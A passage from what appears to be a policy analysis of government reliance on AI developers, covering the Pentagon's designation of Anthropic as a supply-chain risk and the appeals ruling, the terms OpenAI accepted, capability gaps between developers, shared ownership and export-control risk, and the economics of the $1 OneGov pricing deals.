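On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that the law does not require malice, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and so cost lives. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour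 because national security was at stake.

The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a potential military operation. Both seem minor in Lin's account. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

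The courts could disagree about malice without contradicting each other because the two statutes are worded differently, but their findings about motive did conflict. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under the 2018 law too, and so would have found the designation unlawful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by another law firm, criticises the majority for treating Anthropic's ability to train and update its model as a risk in itself. Any software supplier can update its product, so this reasoning could apply widely.

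On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). Full courts seldom agree to such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by 5 December, so the exclusion stands, though Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

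### What the other developers accepted

Only parts of OpenAI's agreement are public. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) compares those parts with Anthropic's terms. The last row of this table also draws on Lin's findings about Claude Gov.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Some uses banned, lawful or not | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
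| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic wanted a say | Mainly the Pentagon |
| Technical enforcement | None once the model is installed | OpenAI says it runs safety filters in the cloud |

Suppose an analyst legally buys the location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asks a model to work out who attended a protest. Anthropic could call this mass surveillance and a breach of its terms, even if no law forbids it. An "any lawful use" term would let the analyst proceed if the Pentagon's lawyers approved. The clause that OpenAI later added might prohibit it, but the Pentagon could argue that it was analysing a security threat and the surveillance was incidental. Tillipman thinks the clause's word "intentionally" could defeat the prohibition unless the contract also defines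 domestic surveillance.

A contractor that disagrees with the Pentagon's reading of a contract has little immediate recourse. Under ordinary federal contracts, it usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Tillipman suspects that these agreements are a more flexible type, in which even that process applies only if the parties write it in.

OpenAI's main defence is that its engineers control the safety filters and can check that the Pentagon keeps to its limits. If that works, it would be a stronger safeguard than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. OpenAI accepted less say over what the limits mean, but claims more power to enforce them. It is unclear what would happen if a filter blocked something the contract allows. Tillipman points out that Hegseth's January order called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military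 applications, which suggests that Hegseth would expect the contract to override the filter.

Some see the episode, with good reason, as evidence that rivalry led developers to accept weaker terms. OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also told staff he expected at least one other developer, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that believes this will expect to lose the work if it insists on limits.

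But Hegseth had demanded the term from every supplier in January, before the break, and by his account the other vendors had never objected to it. Some of them might have accepted it even if he had left Anthropic alone. Competition for customers and staff, though, gave suppliers a reason to resist the term. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Within days OpenAI added its surveillance clause. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

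Anthropic's rivals took the Pentagon's business, which does not look like an oligopoly acting together. If all four developers had insisted on Anthropic's two bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force the companies to comply, or do without frontier models.

### Whether rivals ended Anthropic's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. By his account, the other vendors solved the problem. The outcome is consistent with that, since the Pentagon got the term it wanted and moved most of the work elsewhere. Something similar happened in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme behind today's targeting platform, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the contract, and Google is now among the companies that have agreed to all lawful uses.

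Anthropic's hold over the military was probably never as strong as Hegseth suggested. It could refuse to sell a new version of Claude or to renew a contract, but it could not switch off installed copies or block a particular request. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could also put pressure on Anthropic. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

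The military's work continued in the spring because Anthropic kept cooperating, installed copies of its models kept running, and the government could threaten to compel the company by law. The other vendors mattered later, when they allowed the Pentagon to leave Anthropic for good. The government never gave in to Anthropic's terms, so this was not developer capture. The episode also did not test what happens when a supplier leaves abruptly.

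Joel Thayer, a lawyer who backed the government in the appeals case, makes the strongest argument for the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it should not reserve control over lawful uses of a product that military missions depend on. This concern is reasonable because Amodei is unelected. It justifies changing supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but not necessarily the wider ban.

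### What the rivals let the Pentagon do

A government that can easily replace a supplier can also punish it without doing itself much harm. In the same meeting, Hegseth mentioned the other vendors and threatened to blacklist Anthropic. The ban he announced went far beyond replacing Claude. Anthropic estimated that, if the full restrictions took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

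Seventeen former national security officials argued against the designation in a brief to the D.C. Circuit on 20 October, according to MeriTalk. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The officials noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it, and called this sequence "the hallmark of pretext". They also warned that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Their brief is advocacy, and two of the three appeals judges had already rejected a claim of retaliation. But Lin reached a similar view of the motive after examining the evidence in detail.

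Whether citizens lost any protection is less clear. In February, according to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's bans would have restricted the Pentagon little, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide which uses to allow. The Constitution and the surveillance laws still apply, whichever model the Pentagon uses. The bans would have mattered most if this or a later administration had interpreted those laws loosely, and the Pentagon's agreements with other developers now give it more room to do so.

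Rivals were probably not essential to removing the bans, because the Pentagon had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without them. But compelling Anthropic would have been slower and more contentious, and the company would presumably have challenged it in court. With OpenAI ready to sign, the Pentagon did not have to try it. Forethought's analysis of coups identified the same weakness, that a leader refused by one developer can take the order to another. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should decide such limits, rather than leave them to contracts.

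### One model on the classified networks

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors and left the military with an inferior tool. He said in May that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model. He has an interest in blaming earlier decisions, since his own department caused the disruption by banning Claude, but the evidence supports his explanation. If a second model had been running on the classified networks in February, the Pentagon could have changed supplier sooner and would have had less reason to threaten compulsion.

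When the Pentagon issued its ban, Lockheed Martin said it would look to other model providers and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single provider for any part of its work. This was the company's own assessment, made in the first week, but it contrasts sharply with the Pentagon's six-month transition.

Avoiding such reliance would have taken money and time. Michael said that integrating a model into classified systems takes far more work than running it on a public cloud, and Anthropic's clearance alone took a year and a half. The Pentagon is now paying for some of that work, but it has shut out a leading developer, so it has fewer models to choose from than if it had kept Claude as one of several. It may also be heading towards divided supply. Michael praised ChatGPT and Grok for having different strengths "depending on the mission". Rand Waldron, a vice-president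 at Oracle, which sells to the Pentagon, told Nextgov/FCW in an article carried by Washington Technology that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. He predicted that different models would suit coding, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. If the Pentagon gives each of those jobs to one model, it could have four suppliers and still need months to replace the one it uses for targeting.

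## Are the rival developers good enough and independent enough to replace one another?

The Pentagon could replace most of Claude's work in 2026 because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models that could do it. Whether other governments can count on a replacement depends on how far the best developer is ahead of the rest, and on whether a problem that cut off one developer would also cut off its rivals.

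### How far ahead is the leader?

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole jobs instead of exam questions, is a useful measure of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent attempts each project from start to finish and succeeds only if its work is as good as a client would expect from a professional.

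When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. By the following summer, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent. Anthropic chose the comparison, and Astra was already two months old.

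The top score doubled about every three months over that period, so a twofold gap is equivalent to a lag of about three months. Astra, launched in September, beat the score of Anthropic's June model, which suggests a similar lag. The same lag will produce a smaller gap as scores approach 100 per cent.

It is harder to say how often the lead changes, because the answer depends on the test. Anthropic's models had the top published score on this index before the summer, after it and again in November. But the newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a "rough patch" for the company in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by Astra. Some Pentagon users also preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. A lead that customers notice seems to last for months, not years, so a government that signs a three-year contract with the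 best developer will probably find that another developer is better for part of that time.

Open-weight models, which a government can download and run on its own machines, are also close behind the leading closed American models. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the gap is just over four months. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, so it may be inclined to underestimate the gap.

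### When a few months matter

A lag of this size hardly matters for drafting letters. Once a model writes letters that staff can send after light editing, a better model saves them little time. Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples values Arden's letter-writing at £100 million and Brook's at £95 million. If Brook charges £30 million and switching costs £10 million, the ministry would get £55 million in net value from switching to Brook. That is more than the £40 million it would get from Arden without a rival, so its threat to leave is credible.

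Finding software flaws is different because attackers are looking for the same flaws. If a ministry's model misses one, an attacker with a better model may find it, so whether the ministry's model is good enough depends on how good the attackers' models are.

*Sovereign by necessity?* summarises a comparison of models on this kind of work by British and American government testers in July 2026. They tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven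 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might get less help from them. Even so, a model that is only a few months behind overall can fail completely at the hardest part of a particular task.

The pace of improvement explains why. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months before. At a steady rate, that is about 50 per cent more steps every four months. Most real attacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so an agency with a weaker model can partly protect itself by fixing those.

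If Brook's model is worth only half as much as Arden's for this work, the ministry would gain only £10 million (50 − 30 − 10) by leaving. Arden could then keep its price at £60 million if only a credible threat to leave affects the price, or charge £55 million if the two sides split what remains. The lack of a close substitute may be why the Pentagon found Claude Mythos harder to give up than the rest of Claude.

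Even a good replacement may lack the computing power to take on more work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". A single ministry's work would be a tiny part of a frontier developer's load. But if a large developer failed, many of its customers would turn to the same few rivals at once, and a ministry without a contract for extra volume might have to wait.

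### Who owns and supplies whom

Rivals of similar quality may still not be independent, because they share owners and rent computers from one another. Anthropic is the clearest example. When it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Amazon was left with 14.6 per cent of the company and Google with 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, but an ownership cap currently prevents this.

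Microsoft is OpenAI's largest known corporate investor. It owned 24 per cent at the end of September, down from about 27 per cent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, has invested in both developers, according to Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?*. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026).

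Anthropic has also committed to pay its investors Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion for computing over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Company | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI | Anthropic's minimum computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | about 5% | $110.0 billion |
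| Google | 13.4% | none reported | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | size unreported | 24% | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | size unreported | size unreported | none (makes some of the chips) |

Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from another rival, SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion in connection with a data centre planned for OpenAI in Ohio.

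These ties could hurt a government if a cloud company favoured its own models over those of a developer that rents its computers. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" when computers are scarce. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' online stores, where those companies can also see its prices. Google could use that knowledge when it offers Gemini to a ministry that Anthropic is also selling to. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, says they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about.

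Anthropic has protected itself much as a government might, by using several suppliers. It runs its models on four kinds of chip and has built software that moves work between clouds, so losing one would probably slow it down without stopping it. It also plans to lease data centres of its own. OpenAI may now use clouds other than Azure. Cloud providers also need the developers' business, and cutting off OpenAI would be expensive for Microsoft. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

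### Do shared owners make rivals compete less?

Shared investors might also weaken competition without telling the developers what to do. Suppose Brook makes a profit of £15 million on a government contract, and Arden could win the contract with a lower price and make £10 million. An investor who owns a tenth of Arden and nothing else would gain £1 million from the switch. An investor who owns a tenth of both would gain £1 million on Arden but lose £1.5 million on Brook, so would prefer Arden not to bid. If most of Arden's shareholders were in that position, its managers might feel less pressure to undercut Brook.

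José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this idea on American airlines in a 2018 study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. The same few fund managers own large stakes in several competing airlines. The researchers found that fares rose on routes where this overlap grew, and estimated that fares were several per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners. To rule out other explanations, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which increased the overlap on some routes more than others and was presumably not made because of air fares.

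Critics object mainly to how the study measured the overlap. Its index combines the investors' stakes with each airline's share of passengers on the route, and passenger shares change for many reasons that also affect fares, such as a rival's withdrawal. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone argued in 2022 that passenger shares, not ownership stakes, produced the link with fares. They also questioned how the study treated airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little control. Other critics say a fund that owns a few per cent of an airline is unlikely to influence the fare on a particular route. Defenders answer that the fund only has to refrain from pressing managers to compete harder. The dispute is unresolved, so the study gives reason to watch for the effect in AI but doesn't show that it exists there.

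The stakes in AI developers are larger than a typical fund's stake in an airline, but they are lopsided. If Anthropic took that £15 million contract from OpenAI and earned £10 million on it, Amazon would gain about £1.46 million through Anthropic and lose about £0.75 million through OpenAI, so it would still want Anthropic to win. Microsoft would lose far more than it gained, but it can't stop Anthropic from bidding, because the shares held by Anthropic's business partners carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board.

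Investors can also gain influence in other ways. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But a revenue target would push Anthropic to win more customers, including Google's. Nvidia probably also benefits from competition, because competing developers buy more chips. OpenAI's readiness to take Anthropic's place at the Pentagon is further evidence that the two still compete, though it happened before some of these investments.

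### Five suppliers and one government

A country without its own frontier developer also risks having one American export order cut off all its suppliers, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all American.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly governments can lose access to a developer's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order cited national security and covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries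 lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order that June covered only Anthropic, so a foreign ministry that had also tested an OpenAI or Google model could have moved its work to that model. But the law that allowed the order does not single out Anthropic, and a government worried that Fable could help foreign hackers might have the same worry about a rival's model of similar ability.

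Suppose each American developer has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a 2 per cent chance that Washington cuts off access to all of them. With one supplier, the ministry has a 6.9 per cent chance of losing its AI service. A second supplier that can do the same work reduces this to about 2.2 per cent. Three more reduce it only to about 2 per cent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from Washington. These probabilities are invented, but whatever the true ones are, adding American suppliers cannot bring the risk below the chance of an American ban.

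Few countries can escape by training a frontier model themselves, because the cost multiplies by two to three and a half every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* instead recommends a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation and open-weight models. Washington cannot switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded, but the ministry still needs enough computers to run it. That is a serious obstacle with a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, so a ministry that relies on them may face pressure from Washington and depend on Beijing for new versions.

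### Counting the suppliers

For ordinary office work, the US government has at least four suppliers that make their own decisions: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon has three of them while its ban on Anthropic lasts. The ties between these companies do not yet seem to stop them from competing for contracts, though they may want the same laws. For the hardest work, such as finding software flaws, perhaps one or two developers have a good enough model at any time, and they may not be the same ones six months later.

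Contracts with several developers give less protection against a computing shortage than they appear to. Anthropic rents computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI's owner, so a problem at Google could affect both Gemini and part of Anthropic's capacity. An agency that buys Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to guard against a cloud failure should probably not count Google and Anthropic as two fully separate suppliers, and should check which cloud each of its systems uses.

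A ministry outside the United States and China that buys from all four developers can turn to the other three if one raises its price or refuses a task, but it could lose all four at once if Washington restricts exports. If it also runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it has a fallback, at least for work where being about four months behind the leading models does little harm.

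## Does competition between developers keep prices down?

In August 2025 OpenAI offered every US federal agency a year of ChatGPT for $1. GSA announced the deal under OneGov, its programme for buying software centrally, and invited other American AI companies to follow. Six days later, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to agencies, Congress and the courts at the same price. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents the following week (Washington Technology, *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*, 2025). In September xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents, which GSA called its lowest price and longest term so far. Such services usually cost $20 to $35 per user a month commercially (Bell, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, 2025), so an agency with 50,000 staff would normally have paid between $12 million and $21 million a year.

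The "current terms" below come from GSA's *Buy SI* page, which GSA last updated on 25 November 2026. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

| Developer | First offer | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
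| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and neither sets a minimum order. OpenAI has also waived a licence fee of $15 per user a month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. That fee would have cost an agency with 50,000 staff $9 million a year. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

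Metered bills are harder to predict than subscriptions. The research firm Forrester warned in August that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Suppose 950 of an office's 1,000 staff each use $5 of AI a month and the other 50 each use $400. The monthly bill is $24,750, of which the heavy users account for $20,000. If 50 of the light users start using AI as heavily, the bill rises by about 80 per cent to $44,500, even though the price has not changed.

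GSA claims that OneGov has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it on AI, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. In September, GSA had estimated the AI savings at about $1.4 billion for tools available to roughly 3.5 million employees, but it did not explain its method. That is $400 per employee, or about $33 a month over a year, close to the commercial price of one subscription. GSA may have multiplied a list price by the number of people with access. If so, it overstated the saving, because few agencies would have bought full-price subscriptions for everyone.

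### Why firms sell below cost

A developer that sells a year of its service for a dollar presumably expects to earn the money back later. Suppose Arden and Brook would each spend £20 million a year to supply the ministry, and changing supplier would cost the ministry £30 million. In the second year, the firm that already has the work can charge up to £50 million, because a rival selling at cost would charge £20 million and the move would cost another £30 million. The incumbent can therefore make a profit of up to £30 million that year.

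Both firms expect this, so they bid below cost for the first year. Each will bid as low as minus £10 million, which means paying the ministry £10 million to take the service. The winner then loses £30 million in the first year and recovers it in the second. Over the two years the ministry pays −10 + 50 = £40 million, which is what the service costs to supply. In this example lock-in costs the ministry nothing overall, because competition for the contract pushes the first-year price below cost by the full amount of the second-year profit.

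A firm can rarely charge a negative price. If the lowest possible price is zero, the winner loses £20 million in the first year and earns £30 million in the second, for a net profit of £10 million, while the ministry pays £50 million. The federal prices of 2025 were close to zero, so they look more like this second case.

Firms that cannot cut prices further can still compete by adding free extras. xAI promised agencies dedicated engineers, Anthropic offered technical support, and OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. If Arden had to spend another £10 million on extras like these to win, it would make no profit over the two years. The extras would fully compensate the ministry only if it valued them at £10 million, which is doubtful if they are training sessions it did not ask for.

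The refund also doesn't reduce the supplier's leverage. In the second year the ministry would still lose £30 million by leaving, however little it paid in the first. Arden could hold its price at £20 million and add a restriction on use that cost the ministry £25 million, and the ministry would still do better to accept it than to leave. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Nina-Simone Edwards, a technology policy researcher at Georgetown University, made a similar objection to the dollar deals, arguing that they were about power and not price.

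A ministry can protect itself against the price rise by fixing both years' prices before it signs. At £20 million a year, it would spend £40 million, which is £10 million less than if the first year were free and the second cost £50 million. It would also lose the low opening price, which may be one reason such contracts are unpopular. An official who signs a deal with a free first year can announce a saving, and a successor may have to find the £50 million.

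The example also assumes that both firms can afford to lose money for a year. A small company usually can't, and if it drops out, fewer bidders remain to push the price down. Large firms have long used this tactic, as Microsoft did with its free security upgrades.

### The protests against the dollar deals

American purchasing law calls this tactic "buying-in". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* describes it as bidding below expected cost in the hope of raising the contract's price later or winning overpriced follow-on contracts. The regulation's *3.501 Buying-in* requires the official in charge to make sure that the contractor does not recover its losses later, rather than simply banning low bids.

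Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI software to the government, challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 15 August 2025 and later challenged Google's. It argued that a $1 price for unlimited use departed from commercial practice, risked lock-in, and would hinder future open competition. It also claimed that the products did not meet federal security requirements. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, accepted that the government could negotiate volume discounts but told Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that he did not know how these offers had passed GSA's legal review.

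GAO, which rules on such protests, dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in two rulings issued the same day, both titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025). GSA had not awarded any new contracts. ChatGPT and Claude were already on the price list of Carahsoft, a reseller that also carries products from more than 300 other companies, and GSA had only changed their prices. GAO normally reviews changes to an existing contract only if they go beyond its original scope, and only when an actual or prospective bidder for that contract asks. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier, not a bidder.

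GAO therefore did not rule on any of the allegations, and the legality of the offers remains untested. The same reasoning would seem to deny standing to any company that sells to the government only through Carahsoft, even if it competes directly with the firm offering the dollar price. As a result, the companies that below-cost offers hurt most may be unable to protest them.

Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised HHS's contract with Anthropic, analysed the offers in a March 2026 paper that FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) discusses. She argues that the nominal price makes a deal sound low-risk, while the serious drawbacks, including dependence and a weaker bargaining position, appear later. The lock-in she describes is mainly behavioural. Most of these chatbots do similar things, and an agency could technically switch, but its staff have built habits and stored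 projects around the one they use. She advises agencies to secure their terms before adopting a tool, because the leverage they have then "will not survive renewal".

Agencies seem to have had little chance to compare renewal prices before they adopted the tools. In August 2026, about six weeks before three of the offers were due to expire, Google's page on Carahsoft's website said only that customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's said that its price would depend on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave no renewal terms. GSA had let agencies build the tools into their work for a year before the public could see what the second year would cost.

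### What happened when the offers ended

In the worked example, the price jumps from zero to more than twice the cost of supply. Federal prices have not risen as sharply. Two of the four developers still charge less than a dollar, and the other two give large discounts on their commercial prices. The discounted prices may still be well above the cost of supply, which the developers do not publish. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to justify their renewal prices with figures on usage and running costs. But the announcements of the new deals give only a percentage discount, so agencies would pay more if a developer raised the price to which the percentage applies.

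The HHS contract suggests that dependence has so far been cheap. FedScoop reported that HHS used a procedure for small purchases, which normally applies to contracts below $350,000. At $20 per user a month, $350,000 would pay for about 2,900 people for six months, a small part of a department that had given Claude to its whole workforce. Either few employees needed it or HHS got a price far below $20. Timm was not sure that HHS had chosen the right procedure, so the contract could be worth more.

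The terms may have been mild partly because agencies could try several tools at once for a few dollars. Staff who already know both Claude and ChatGPT can switch between them more easily. If that familiarity cut the ministry's switching cost from £30 million to £5 million, the incumbent could charge no more than £25 million in the second year. Each developer may have hoped to tie agencies to its own product, but their combined offers made it easier for agencies to leave any of them. GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that some agencies also used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

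The less comforting explanation is that the developers are waiting to raise prices. Smeltzer also said that prices will "eventually increase". Meanwhile, usage is growing so quickly that total spending matters more than the unit price. Anthropic says that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year. An agency whose use grew that much would pay 12 times what its original use would have cost at full price, even with a 40 per cent discount.

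A low opening price can also help a developer sell something larger. The Department of Transportation chose Google's office software under a five-year contract worth $89 million. According to FedScoop, executives at Google and Carahsoft said savings from OneGov had made the contract possible. The department may well have got a good price, but it will probably find Google's office software harder to leave than Google's chatbot.

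### Could four sellers keep prices high without agreeing to?

Even if developers compete for agencies' business now, they might begin to collude tacitly once their market shares settle. Fear that rivals would retaliate against a price cut could be enough to keep prices up without any meeting or agreement.

Suppose that n firms sell the same service at the same cost. If they all charge the same high price, they share a profit of £60 million a year equally. One firm could undercut the rest slightly, win all the business and make almost £60 million for a year. The others would then cut their prices to cost, and no firm would make a profit again.

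Let d be the value today of £1 of profit next year. If a firm keeps its price high, it expects profits worth 60/n from this year, d × 60/n from next year, d² × 60/n from the year after, and so on, which add up to (60/n)/(1 − d). If it undercuts, it gets 60. The high price therefore holds when (60/n)/(1 − d) is at least 60, which means d is at least 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

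If d is 0.6, sharing the market is worth 30/0.4 = £75 million to each of two firms, so neither undercuts the other. With three firms, it is worth 20/0.4 = £50 million to each, so at least one will undercut the others.

Four firms may not be enough to prevent collusion. If a business can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, its discount factor, d, is about 0.91, and at that value even ten firms could keep the price high. But if there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a new model upsets the market and ends the collusion, d falls to 0.91 × 0.7, or about 0.64, which is high enough for two firms to collude but not three.

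### Two sellers or four in the laboratory

The formula describes when high prices could last, but not whether firms would reach them. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier laboratory markets and ran their own with two, three, four and five sellers. Each player chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. If each player chooses the most profitable output given what the others produce, total output settles at what is called the Cournot level. Output below that level raises the price and is the sign of collusion.

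Pairs of sellers colluded to some extent, and groups of three tended to produce at the Cournot level. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above that level.

One objection is that real companies have more time to learn to trust one another than sellers in a laboratory session do. Other researchers had found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds gradually became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the long experiment and got the same result with two sellers. With four sellers, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Cournot level throughout.

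The finding that two sellers collude more than four has held up well, but four is not a threshold. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews an experiment by Fonseca and colleagues in which sellers who could not communicate became more collusive when their number fell from six to four, and again when it fell to two. Losing any supplier may therefore weaken competition somewhat.

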